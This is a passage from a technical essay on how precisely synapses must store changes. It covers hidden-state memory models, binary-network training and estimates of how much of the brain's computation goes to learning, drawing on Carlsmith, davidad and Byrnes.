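- The learning rule makes mistakes. With a single synapse, they are *r* times as large as the correction. With *n* synapses, mistakes of the same overall size relative to the correction spread over all of them in random directions and partly cancel, so the error in the total falls to *rc*/√*n*.
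- Each synapse drifts by σ, whatever the learning rule does. The drifts add up to σ√*n* in the total.

By the same reasoning as for drift in the previous section, with *h* again the curvature of the error, the slope that remains once the error is steady is

*g* = ½*h* × (*c* + *r*²*c*/*n* + *n*σ²/*c*)

The second term, which comes from the learning rule's mistakes, is new, and the third now covers the drift of all *n* synapses. The best number of synapses is *rc*/σ. If the mistakes are four times the correction and the drift is a quarter of it, that number is 16:

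| Parallel synapses | Remaining slope, no drift | Remaining slope, with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 256 | 1.1 | 17.1 |

(The slopes are in units of ½*hc*.) A more accurate learning rule needs fewer synapses, and a larger number is worthwhile when synapses are less noisy. Without drift, adding synapses always helps, but each addition helps less than the last.

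The upper limit assumes that every synapse drifts by the same amount, even when it carries only a small share of the total, and this may not be true in the brain. If drift were proportional to strength, dividing a connection among *n* synapses would also divide each one's drift by *n*, and the drift of the total would fall as 1/√*n*. Extra synapses would then reduce the effect of both kinds of noise. Bartol and colleagues found that small spines matched as closely as large ones, relative to their size, which is some evidence for proportional drift, but the finding comes from only 17 pairs.

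Redundancy also can't correct a learning rule that makes the same error at every synapse, because only random errors cancel across synapses. Similarly, a constant bias in FP4 gradients leaves an error that further training can't remove.

### From small tasks to whole brains

The chip studies show that a few bits per synapse can be enough to learn something. Their networks have between 20 and about 200,000 synapses, and only one layer learns in each. This avoids much of the difficulty of learning in a deep network, where a synapse's effect on the result depends on many layers above it. Friedmann and colleagues' network also scored only 0.54 out of a possible 1 with perfect weights, so their test provides little evidence about how coarse synapses affect highly accurate performance.

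A result from 1,250 synapses can't show that the same method would work with trillions. In Nikdan and colleagues' FP8 runs of language models with stochastic rounding alone, the disadvantage grew fivefold between the smallest model and the largest. The brain may differ, because its synapses may not have to support anything like a long backward pass.

The theoretical results cover large networks and make it plausible that individual synaptic changes can be far noisier than the changes in a computer's master weights, provided that many synapses contribute to each result. However, these results mostly concern the storage of random patterns, or a learning rule that already changes synapses in roughly the right direction. Neither noise nor redundancy explains how a brain would get such a rule.

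The trade-off between learning and forgetting is harder to avoid, because it doesn't depend on the task. One motor skill is estimated to involve about 410,000 synapses in a mouse's motor cortex. If each synapse had two strength levels and the best possible switching probability, and every later memory rewrote all of them at random, the skill would become indistinguishable from noise after about 235 further memories, or less than four hours at one memory a minute. Since animals keep skills and memories for weeks or longer, either later learning leaves most of those synapses alone, or the brain keeps renewing old memories, or a synapse stores information beyond its present strength.

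## Hidden synaptic state as a store for small changes

A synapse could keep old memories longer if it stored more than its current strength. This hidden state might also act like a master weight, collecting changes too small to alter the strength. Programs that train binary networks already use such a store.

### One update in a binary network

In a binary network, every weight is +1 or −1 when the network runs. During training, the program also stores a hidden weight for each binary one, a real number whose sign gives the binary weight. It calculates gradients with the binary weights but applies the updates to the hidden weights.

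Suppose that a hidden weight is 0.025, the learning rate is 0.01 and the gradient is 1 at every step:

| Updates so far | Hidden weight | Binary weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | +1 |
| 1 | 0.015 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.005 | +1 |
| 3 | −0.005 | −1 |

The first update changes the hidden weight but not its sign, so the binary weight has the same effect in the next forward pass. The third update flips the sign. Without the hidden weight, the program would have to either flip the binary weight immediately or discard the update.

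A master weight accumulates updates in the same way, but it stays close to its rounded copy, whereas a binary weight of +1 can come from a hidden weight of 0.005 or 5.

### Weight or inertia?

Helwegen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Latent Weights Do Not Exist* that only the sign of the hidden number is a weight, and that the number's magnitude is inertia, the amount of opposing gradient needed to flip the sign.

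When trained networks were run with their hidden weights in place of the binary ones, accuracy stayed about the same or fell. It should have risen if binary weights approximate the hidden ones, as is usually assumed. The result is not very surprising, because training had only ever adjusted these networks to work with binary weights, but it does show that the extra digits in a hidden weight are not simply a more accurate version of the weight.

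Helwegen and colleagues also proved that, in the simplest form of this training, multiplying the learning rate and all the starting hidden weights by the same number leaves the binary network unchanged at every step. In one experiment, a learning rate of 1 worked much better than 0.01, but keeping the rate at 0.01 and making the starting weights 100 times smaller gave the same improvement. Only the size of a hidden weight relative to its updates matters, because it determines how many updates it takes to flip the binary weight.

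Their own optimizer, Bop, drops the hidden weight and keeps a running average *m* of each weight's gradients *g*:

*m* ← (1 − γ) *m* + γ*g*

It flips a weight when *m* has the same sign as the weight and a magnitude above a threshold. When the signs match, moving the weight toward its opposite value should reduce the error. The table compares accuracies, though the ImageNet figures for hidden weights come from other papers.

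| Network and task | Hidden weights | Bop |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| BinaryNet, ImageNet | 40.1% | 41.1% |
| XNOR-Net, ImageNet | 44.2% | 45.9% |
| BiReal-Net, ImageNet | 56.4% | 56.6% |

Bop keeps one real number per weight, compared with three for hidden weights trained with Adam, but that number still needs high precision. On ImageNet, γ fell from 0.0001 to 0.000001 during training. When the gradient is zero, the stored average should therefore shrink by one part in 10,000 per step at first and one part in a million later. Recording those changes takes about 13 and 20 mantissa bits, respectively. In the inertia view, the store holds evidence for or against a flip instead of a precise weight, but it is still needed. Bonin's binary networks, which learned well with 8-bit buffers, are better evidence than Bop that the store can be small.

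### A synapse with two strengths and many depths

Neuroscientists proposed hidden states for a different reason, to stop new memories from erasing old ones. In the model from *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories* (Fusi, Drew and Abbott, 2005), a synapse is either weak or strong, and at each strength it can be at one of several depths. Deeper states are more stable. At depth *i* (except the last), an event that opposes the present strength switches the synapse with probability 1/2^(*i*−1), which is 1 at depth 1, 1/2 at depth 2 and 1/4 at depth 3. A synapse that switches always lands at depth 1 of the other strength. An event that agrees with the present strength leaves that strength unchanged but may move the synapse one level deeper, with the same probabilities.

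A strong synapse at depth 1 that receives another strengthening event therefore moves to depth 2. Its effect on the receiving neuron is unchanged, but the next weakening event has only a 50% chance of success. Neuroscientists use the term metaplasticity for such a change in how easily a synapse can be modified.

The paper estimates that a synapse meets conditions for a possible change about every five seconds. At that rate, it says, a memory in a million simple synapses that always switch would last about 30 seconds, compared with 14 hours in a million cascade synapses. The second figure is too generous, because it uses only the way lifetime scales with the number of synapses, *N*^(2/3), and leaves out the coefficient. The paper's own fit for a cascade with *n* depths is

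signal / noise = 12√*N* / (5*n* × (1 + *t*^(3/4)))

where *t* is the number of later events per synapse. With a million synapses and 15 depths, which the paper gives as the best number, this falls to 1 after about 860 events, or 72 minutes.

Memories would last 368 events in simple synapses with the best possible switching probability, so the cascade only slightly more than doubles their lifetime. It increases the strength of new memories by more, with a fresh memory starting at over 100 times the noise, compared with 2.7 times in those simple synapses. Fusi and colleagues also simulated a mixture of simple synapses with fixed switching probabilities covering the same range. This mixture did worse than the cascade, so part of the benefit comes from letting each synapse's history set its stability.

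A cascade synapse with 15 depths at each of two strengths has 30 states, or 4.9 bits, only one of which is visible as strength. Unlike a hidden weight, the synapse doesn't keep a running sum of past changes. For example, a weakening event at strong depth 3 either does nothing or moves the synapse straight to weak depth 1, so it never cancels just one earlier strengthening event.

### Linked variables at different speeds

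Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, replaced the depths with a chain of variables that influence one another. They compare the chain to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker represents the synaptic strength, and the other levels are hidden. Strengthening the synapse adds liquid to the first beaker, and weakening it removes some.

If all levels start at zero and one event raises the first to 1, an eighth of the difference flows into the second beaker in the next time step. The first level falls to 0.875, and the second, in a beaker twice as wide, rises to 0.0625. Successive beakers double in size and successive tubes halve, so each variable changes four times more slowly than the one before. With 12 variables, the slowest has a time scale of about 34 million memories, or 64 years at one memory a minute.

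Liquid also flows back. If repeated strengthening has filled several beakers, a single weakening event empties only the first, and the others partly refill it.

In this model, a memory's signal fades as 1/√*t*. Any slower power law would let the strengths grow without limit as memories accumulated. The memory's lifetime is roughly proportional to *N*/log *N*, compared with √*N* in earlier models. For a million synapses, an idealized version of the formula gives about 80,000 events, or four to five days at one event every five seconds. Benna and Fusi calculate that a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses could gain a factor of almost 10 million. This assumes random memory patterns and perfect readout of every relevant synapse, so it is an upper limit on what neurons could recover. The gain also largely disappears if strengthening and weakening are out of balance.

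The hidden variables can be coarse. In most of the simulations, each had between 20 and 50 levels, and the program rounded it stochastically after every step. The slowest variable needed only two levels. Twelve 35-level variables hold 62 bits in total, or 46 bits if the number of levels falls evenly from 35 to 2 across them. Both totals exceed the size of a 32-bit master weight, although each variable is much coarser than that weight.

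*Efficient online learning with low-precision synaptic variables* (Benna and Fusi, 2017), a later paper on electronic synapses, shows why a single high-precision sum would not work as well. It describes a counter that goes up or down by one at each event and whose sign is the synaptic strength. A 14-bit counter has 16,384 values, and an event changes the strength only in synapses whose counters are about to cross zero, roughly one in 16,384. In a million synapses, a new memory's signal would be about 0.06 times the noise, too faint to detect. A network in training can use such a counter because gradients from many examples push a weight in the same direction, but an animal may have to remember something that happened only once.

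Adding seven marker bits fixes this problem by recording the direction in which different parts of the counter last moved. This brings the total to 21 bits per synapse, compared with 35 for a version of the beaker model with the same seven time scales. Benna and Fusi also point out that binary synapses can store a number of memories proportional to *N* if they are rounded only after learning. That requires a finer temporary store during learning, as in the training of a 4-bit network.

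### How much a hidden state can achieve

In *A memory frontier for complex synapses* (2013), Lahiri and Ganguli proved limits for every synapse that has two strengths and *M* internal states with random transitions between them. A fresh memory's signal cannot exceed √*N* times the noise, and the sum of the signal over all later times cannot exceed √*N*(*M* − 1). Together, these limits imply that a memory can last at most

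√*N* × (*M* − 1) / *e*

events. With two states, this is √*N*/*e*, the best lifetime of a simple synapse. The table applies the results to a million synapses.

| Type of synapse | Fresh signal, relative to noise | Lifetime in events |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, always switches | 1,000 | 7 |
| Two states, best switching probability | 2.7 | 368 |
| Cascade with 30 states | over 100 | about 860 |
| Limits for any synapse with 30 states | 1,000 | 10,700 |
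| Linked variables, idealized | about 280 | about 80,000 |

Memories in the cascade last about a twelfth as long as the limit allows. But Fusi notes in a 2021 review that the limit uses the best possible signal for each memory age separately, so there may be no single synapse that reaches it at every age. The designs with the longest lifetimes are chains in which synapses get stuck at either end and hardly learn anything new, which is why they forget so little.

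Linked variables exceed the 30-state limit because they have far more than 30 combined states. The formula also implies that each synapse needs at least about 220 states, or nearly 8 bits, for memories to last 80,000 events in a million two-strength synapses. This is much more than the synapse's one visible bit, but less than a 32-bit number.

### Making large hidden weights harder to flip

*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (Zenke and Laborieux, 2024) connects these models with binary networks. The magnitude of a hidden weight has no effect on the signals in the network, so it can be seen as an internal state of a binary synapse, like the depth in a cascade. But a cascade makes deep states harder to leave, whereas in ordinary training a large hidden weight moves back toward zero as easily as a small one.

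Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues (2020), in *Synaptic Metaplasticity in Binarized Neural Networks*, added this feature. Updates that push a hidden weight *h* away from zero stay the same, while those that push it toward zero are multiplied by

1 − tanh²(1.35 *h*)

This factor is 0.98 when *h* is 0.1, 0.24 when it is 1, and 0.018 when it is 2.

The rule makes sense only if large hidden weights are the important ones. To see why they might be, consider a single weight with error ½(*w* − *w*\*)², where *w* must be +1 or −1 and the ideal value *w*\* is 1.5. With *w* at +1, the gradient is −0.5. The binary weight can't get closer to 1.5, so the gradient never shrinks and the hidden weight keeps growing. Flipping the weight to −1 would raise the error by 3. If *w*\* were 3, the hidden weight would grow four times as fast, and a flip would raise the error by 6. Laborieux and colleagues found the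 same pattern in a network trained on handwritten digits, where flipping weights with larger hidden magnitudes did more damage.

They then trained a network on six tasks in a row, without returning to earlier ones. Each task used the same handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. The table gives the percent accuracy on each task after training on all six. Random guessing would score about 10.

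| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binary network | 9.2 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 97.4 |
| Randomly chosen weights protected | 29.0 | 29.0 | 32.7 | 35.1 | 47.7 | 96.8 |
| Lower learning rate for each new task | 71.1 | 87.2 | 86.1 | 63.7 | 75.1 | 93.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 96.8 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
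| Large hidden weights harder to flip | 96.9 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 97.3 |

Elastic weight consolidation calculates how important each weight was to a finished task and penalizes later changes to that weight, so it requires a signal marking when one task ends and the next begins. The hidden-weight rule does not require this signal. The rule worked much less well in a network with real-valued weights, which kept no more than three tasks above 90%. In that network, a weight stops growing once it reaches a good value, so its size is a poor guide to its importance.

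With ten tasks, the new rule left too few flexible weights for the last ones, and elastic weight consolidation made better use of small networks. Simple synapses have the opposite problem, because new memories always overwrite old ones.

This probably doesn't require storing the hidden weight at very high precision. When the hidden weight is 2, an update of 0.01 toward zero shrinks to about 0.00018, which is too small to change the weight in BF16. But when Laborieux and colleagues set such updates to zero for hidden weights above a threshold, accuracy on ten tasks fell only modestly. Recording that a weight is well established seems to matter more than recording every small update against it.

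The beaker model did not work when applied directly to this kind of training. It assumes that successive changes are random and balanced, whereas training on one task pushes many weights in the same direction for a long time. A modified version worked, and forgot the oldest tasks first. Zenke and Laborieux also describe a reinforcement-learning experiment in which a network with beaker-like synapses could relearn to balance a pole after learning another game, while one with ordinary synapses could not. These tasks are small, but they go beyond the random patterns used in the memory theories.

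### Evidence from real synapses

Real synapses almost certainly have hidden state of some kind. The clearest evidence is that a synapse's response to the same stimulation can depend on its history. Benna and Fusi cite O'Connor and colleagues for the observation that a long series of strengthening events makes synapses more resistant to weakening. O'Connor and colleagues also found that freshly strengthened synapses are easy to weaken, but this is less convincing evidence because a synapse with two strengths and no hidden state would behave the same way.

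Synaptic tagging is a second line of evidence. According to this hypothesis, which Zenke and Laborieux review, the activity that first changes a synapse also leaves a temporary tag. The change fades unless a further trigger makes proteins available and the tagged synapse captures them. Two synapses of equal strength can therefore later diverge in strength. But a tag only has to mark a recent change for possible storage, which might need no more than a bit or two. Some early models captured the idea with a continuous variable that settles into one of two positions, and others did so equally well with a few discrete states, so the tagging experiments don't show how finely graded the hidden state is. Later models needed at least three variables, hidden or visible, to describe the experimental findings.

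Eligibility traces are fading records of recent activity that a later reward can turn into a lasting change, like the decaying traces in Friedmann's simulated chip. Fusi and colleagues suggest that the shallow states of a cascade could act as eligibility traces, with a reward making a synapse more likely to move deeper. Such a trace could be finely graded, but it resembles a gradient not yet applied more than a master weight, because it disappears soon after the event whether or not a reward comes.

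Molecular switches could last much longer. A group of molecules that keep one another active can stay on or off even as individual molecules are replaced, but it stores only one bit. Storing finer values would require using the number of active molecules. Bartol and colleagues proposed the enzyme CaMKII as an averager, but Benna and Fusi estimate that a synapse has only tens of CaMKII molecules. If 30 molecules switched independently and each was on half the time, the number active would have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of about 2.7, allowing perhaps half a dozen distinct levels. The stored value would also last only as long as single molecules keep their state. This favors the beaker model's arrangement, in which fast variables have many levels and slow ones have few.

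The hidden variables could also be spread across different synapses. Benna and Fusi suggest that the fast ones might be synapses in the hippocampus and the slow ones synapses in the cortex, linked by replayed activity. Long-lasting memory in an animal is therefore weak evidence that each synapse contains a complicated store.

### Telling a fine sum from a few states

The tests that Fusi and colleagues proposed can show that a synapse has hidden state, but not how fine it is. They predict that repeated strengthening makes a synapse harder to weaken, and that a synapse which has just switched back is easy to change again. A hidden weight behaves the same way, since it is far from zero in the first case and near zero in the second. Other observations would separate the two:

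| Observation at a single synapse | Fine-grained sum | Cascade of a few states |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening makes later weakening harder | Yes | Yes |
| A synapse that has just switched is easy to switch back | Yes | Yes |
| Number of weak events before a switch, from the same starting point | Nearly constant | Widely scattered |
| A weakening event that fails makes the next one more likely to succeed | Yes | No |

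For the third test, suppose that a switch takes ten weak events on average. If each event adds the same amount to a hidden sum, the switch happens at about the tenth event every time. If each event has a one-in-ten chance of causing the switch, the standard deviation is 9.5 events, and 27% of switches happen within the first three. If the switch requires four random steps in sequence, the standard deviation is in between, at about 4 events.

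The synapses in O'Connor's study switched after anywhere from 1 to 26 pairings. This spread looks more like random switching than steady accumulation, but each synapse's hidden sum may have started at a different distance from the threshold. A fair test would return the same synapse to the same state many times and count the pairings needed each time.

The fourth test checks whether opposite events cancel. A weakening event that doesn't visibly change a synapse still subtracts from a stored sum, but it leaves a cascade synapse at the same depth. An experimenter could strengthen a synapse repeatedly, apply several such events, and see whether the next weakening event is more likely to work than the first.

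Linked variables would have other measurable effects. If a synapse is strengthened many times and then weakened, it should partly recover its strength without further stimulation. Benna and Fusi also propose strengthening and weakening a synapse in random order and measuring how well its strength at one time predicts its strength later. In their model, this correlation falls almost linearly with the logarithm of the delay, while in models in which memories fade faster, it falls steeply and then flattens.

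The experiment needs at least about 1,000 rounds of stimulation, which takes 100 minutes at the simulated rate of ten rounds per minute. Balancing the two kinds of stimulation beforehand could take just as long. Most electrical recordings of a single synapse don't last that long. Recordings with Wiegert and Oertner's light-based method do, but synapses drift over such periods even without stimulation. The correlation would also show only how many time scales a synapse has, not how many levels it can store on each.

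## What brain computation estimates count for learning

Researchers estimate the brain's computation as the number of FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does. Most estimates start from the signals between neurons, because researchers can count synapses and measure firing rates. Nobody can yet count the steps inside a synapse that change its strength, so some estimates leave learning out and others add a rough allowance for it.

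### Estimates with and without learning

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, to perform any task that a human brain can perform. Carlsmith surveyed earlier estimates and made new ones after consulting more than 30 experts.

Most estimates in his survey multiply the number of synapses by an average firing rate and count about one operation for each spike that reaches a synapse. The physicist Max Tegmark, for example, multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections per neuron and one spike per second to get 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, with no term for changes in synapses.

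Other estimates scale up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, which sends its output to the brain through about a million nerve fibers. He assumed that each fiber needs ten detections of edges or motion per second, at 100 calculations each, for a total of 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he arrived at 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. Detecting an edge is a fixed calculation, and the retina is probably less plastic than the rest of the brain, so the scaled-up estimate counts almost no computation for learning.

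Estimates based on vision networks also leave out learning. EfficientNet-B2, which classifies photographs about as accurately as people do, needs about 10⁹ FLOP for one forward pass. People can recognize about ten images per second, and running the network at that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith roughly assumes that the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. He then allows for everything else the visual cortex does and for the ways people see better than the network. Both corrections can raise the estimate, but neither accounts for learning, even though neurons in the visual cortex keep changing with experience while the network's weights stay fixed.

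The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's lower bound includes learning. It allows about 50 FLOP for each spike at a synapse, at least 10 of them for learning. With 240 trillion synapses and five spikes per second, this comes to 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Anders Sandberg divided the brain's power of 20 watts by the least energy that physics allows for an irreversible operation. Those 20 watts also power plasticity, so his result is an upper limit on signalling and learning together.

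| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second | Learning included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | spikes through synapses | 10¹⁵ | No |
| Moravec | retina, scaled up | 10¹⁴ | No |
| Vision network, before corrections | forward passes, scaled up | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | No |
| Sarpeshkar | signalling and learning | at least 6 × 10¹⁶ | Yes, about a fifth |
| Carlsmith | signalling and learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Yes, 1 to 100 FLOP per spike |
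| Sandberg | energy use | at most 1.6 × 10²² | Yes, within the ceiling |

### A budget without a precision

Carlsmith's own estimate assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike per second, giving 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. In the simplest model, each spike adds the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage, which takes one FLOP. He allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse to cover more complicated effects. He guesses that 8 bits would be precise enough, citing several figures, including 4.7 bits from Bartol and colleagues, and leaves the precision unspecified after that.

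For learning, he allows another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, though he thinks the true figure might be below 1. He leaves the overall range at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s because the figures are too rough for their sum to mean much. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough.

The evidence Carlsmith cites for 8 bits is mostly about how finely a synapse's strength or a neuron's voltage is set, which matters for signalling. It doesn't show that 8 bits could record a small change in a synapse's strength, which can take 13 or more bits unless the synapse changes at random or keeps a hidden state. A "FLOP for learning" in his budget could therefore be an 8-bit or a 32-bit operation without changing his total.

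### Carlsmith's reasons

One reason to budget little compute for learning is that many of the changes involved are rare. Carlsmith cites a finding that adult mice gained and lost 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines in two weeks. If a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses replaced 5% of them every two weeks, it would replace about 4 million per second. Even at a million FLOP per replacement, this would take 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 4% of the compute needed for 10¹⁴ spikes per second at one FLOP each.

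Changes in the strength of existing synapses are more common, but much of the chemistry behind them takes seconds or longer. This argument is weaker than it looks because, as Carlsmith notes, a strength that rarely changes may depend on quantities that change all the time. For example, spike-timing-dependent plasticity has to distinguish spikes a few milliseconds apart, even if its effect on the strength appears much later. Carlsmith also mentions an estimate of a million chemical "computations" per second in each neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, that makes 10¹⁷ per second, the top of his range, though it's unclear how many FLOP each computation takes.

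He also looked at what known learning rules cost on a computer:

| Learning rule | How it works | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian rules | change a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, sometimes with a reward signal | 3 to 5 FLOP per update |
| Node perturbation | makes random changes and keeps those that bring reward | less than 2 times a static network |
| Gradient descent | follows the slope of the error | about 2 times a static network |
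| Benna and Fusi's linked variables | keep memories on several time scales | 2 to 30 times a model with one number per synapse |
| Second-order methods | also use the curvature of the error | far more, growing steeply with network size |

Carlsmith had not heard anyone argue that the brain uses second-order methods, so the plausible entries all require fairly little compute. He calls the range for linked variables very uncertain. In one experiment, adding 30 variables per synapse made a network take only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run, but running time doesn't always follow the number of operations.

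The factor of 2 for gradient descent assumes that the backward pass takes as much compute as the forward pass. In a linear layer it takes twice as much, so the factor is 3. The optimizer step also matters more for a brain than for a chip, because an animal that learns from each moment can't spread the step's compute over a batch of examples. For each weight, the forward pass takes 2 FLOP, the backward pass 4 and an Adam update about 11. The total is about 17 FLOP, or about 8.5 times the forward pass alone, which still fits within Carlsmith's budget.

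Energy use gives another rough check. Carlsmith cites an estimate that 54% of the energy in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, goes to spikes and to keeping neurons ready to fire, which leaves 46% for everything else, including plasticity. If computation were proportional to energy use, adding learning would less than double the computation estimate. This is weak evidence because, as Carlsmith acknowledges, processes that use little energy can take many FLOP to simulate.

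Several experts favored budgets in the same range. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter* (2019), the computer scientist put the overhead of learning at a factor of 2, based on algorithms such as backpropagation. He thought a budget of 100 full-precision FLOP per spike was pessimistic, because a synapse probably stores little information and one full-precision operation is worth many 4-bit ones. A budget of 1 to 100 lower-precision operations per spike sounded about right to him.

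The neuroscientist Anthony Zador expects plasticity to take only a small number of FLOP per spike, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation with Professor Anthony Zador* (2019). Adam Marblestone, then at Google DeepMind, gives a best guess of 10 to 100 FLOP per spike overall in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone* (2020). He thinks thousands of FLOP per spike would be very strange, because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms, all of them noisy.

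Some of the experts reasoned from the learning rules in the table, so these opinions are not independent of it. Carlsmith also warns that the people he interviewed may have leaned toward low figures. Others were more open to high figures. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain might adjust its ion channels (the pores that let charged particles into a cell) as well as its synapses, and there are many more channels than synapses.

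### What happens between spikes

The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, estimates about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second. He imagines about ten variables in each small compartment of a neuron, which change about 100 times a second and interact in important, nonlinear ways. These would include the timing signals behind spike-timing-dependent plasticity and the chemical networks that adjust synaptic strength. Chemical processes too slow to affect a forward pass can still matter for learning, and he says his estimate would be much lower for inference alone.

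For 10¹⁴ synapses, davidad's figure gives 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This matches the top of Carlsmith's range, which assumes ten times as many synapses and 100 FLOP per spike. Davidad's figure works out to 1,000 FLOP per spike at one spike per second, and to 10,000 at 0.1 spikes per second, which is well within the range that Marblestone finds strange. Carlsmith had interviewed davidad, so the two estimates are not fully independent either.

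The estimates differ mainly in whether they assume a computer has to keep calculating between spikes. Suppose a synapse keeps a trace of its last spike, and the trace loses 10% of its value every hundredth of a second. If the next spike arrives one second later, a program can get the same result by multiplying the trace by 0.9 a hundred times during that second, or by multiplying it once by 0.9¹⁰⁰ (about 0.00003) when the spike arrives.

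The shortcut works because the decay follows a simple linear rule. Benna and Fusi's chain of linked variables is also linear, apart from its rounding, so a program could jump from spike to spike there too. If the variables in a real synapse influence one another nonlinearly, there is usually no formula for jumping ahead, and the program has to compute the steps in between. Davidad's estimate depends on real synapses having such nonlinear interactions, and on their result affecting what the brain learns. Neuroscientists don't know whether either is true.

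The chain also shows how much the number of operations depends on the details. Moving liquid between two neighboring beakers takes about five operations: finding the difference, scaling it, subtracting it from one level, scaling it for the other beaker's width, and adding it there. The chain's 12 variables have 11 links between them, so one update of the whole chain takes about 55 FLOP.

| How the program updates the synapse | FLOP per synapse per second |
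|---|---|
| Whole chain, once per spike, at one spike per second | 55 |
| Whole chain, 100 times per second | 5,500 |
| Each link at its own pace, the fastest 100 times per second | about 670 |
| Ten variables that all affect one another, 100 times per second | about 20,000 |

In the third row, each link is four times slower than the one before and needs a quarter as many updates, so the whole chain takes a third more computation than its first link. In the last row, each of the ten variables depends on all ten, so each update takes about 100 multiplications and 100 additions. Davidad's 1,000 FLOP lies between these cases.

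Carlsmith calls counting time steps instead of spikes the most salient route to a higher budget for learning. With millisecond steps, each FLOP per synapse per step adds 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He could also imagine changing his mind if simple learning rules turned out to fail in ways that only a more complex and biologically plausible rule would fix, and he cites Benna and Fusi's model as an argument of this kind. But he does not think ignorance about how the brain learns is itself a reason to expect a large number.

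### Byrnes's lower estimate

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starts from Carlsmith's figures and reaches a lower estimate. Byrnes uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI system that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses and a firing rate closer to 0.1 than to 1 per second, and he accepts one FLOP per spike. These values give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

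He would then divide the estimate by another large factor, perhaps 100, because a program could run the brain's learning algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. He compares this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop, which takes vastly less work than using the laptop to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them. The comparison makes some reduction plausible, but he doesn't justify the factor of 100.

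Byrnes concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would be ample to run a human-level AGI at human speed. An RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers, can do about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He puts the chance that a single gaming computer of this kind could run such an AGI at 75%.

The estimate is for running such a system after training, but the system would use a brain-like learning algorithm, so its weights wouldn't be fixed. Whether 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is enough to include learning depends on the firing rate. At 0.1 spikes per second, 10¹⁴ synapses receive 10¹³ spikes per second, which allows 10 FLOP per spike. That is enough for one signalling operation and a Hebbian update. At one spike per second, signalling uses all 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so learning fits only if a more direct program can do the same work with less computation.

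Byrnes does count learning in one comparison. He compares a forward and a backward pass through the language model GPT-3, which he puts at 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, with a thought that occupies a tenth of the cortex for 0.3 seconds. If the cortex does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the thought takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP, ten times as much. But GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and the two passes take about 6 FLOP per weight, or roughly 10¹² FLOP, which reduces the difference to a factor of 3. The comparison also assumes that a thought and one pass through GPT-3 achieve about the same thing, which is hard to check.

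He had to revise his argument about memory more. He had estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information, or 0.001 bits per synapse. In June 2024 he raised that limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorized at least 9,000 books.

He also corrected a confusion between useful information and storage capacity. He now thinks a learner needs much more capacity than the information it ends up using. A small part of the store holds the picture of the world the person believes and acts on. The rest tracks a huge number of weak hypotheses, nearly all of them false, in case evidence for one gradually builds up. This would explain why training a large network and then compressing it tends to work better than training a small one from the start.

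Byrnes kept his headline probabilities, but the correction leaves less margin in his hardware argument, which assumed a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. If the brain's useful information came anywhere near the new limit, it would no longer fit in that memory, and learning would need additional spare capacity.

### Counting operations and bits

A simple example shows how much precision could change these totals. Take 10¹⁴ synapses that each receive one spike per second. Signalling takes one 8-bit operation per spike, and learning adds two 32-bit operations. The number of operations triples, from 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁴ per second. Weighting each operation by its number of bits gives

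8 + 2 × 32 = 72

bits per spike instead of 8, which is nine times as much.

| Work per synapse per second | Operations per second | Operations × bits | Relative to signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling only, 8 bits | 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| With two 16-bit learning operations | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | 5 |
| With one 8-bit and one 32-bit learning operation | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| With two 32-bit learning operations | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ | 9 |
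| With 1,000 8-bit operations for hidden variables | about 10¹⁷ | about 8 × 10¹⁷ | about 1,000 |

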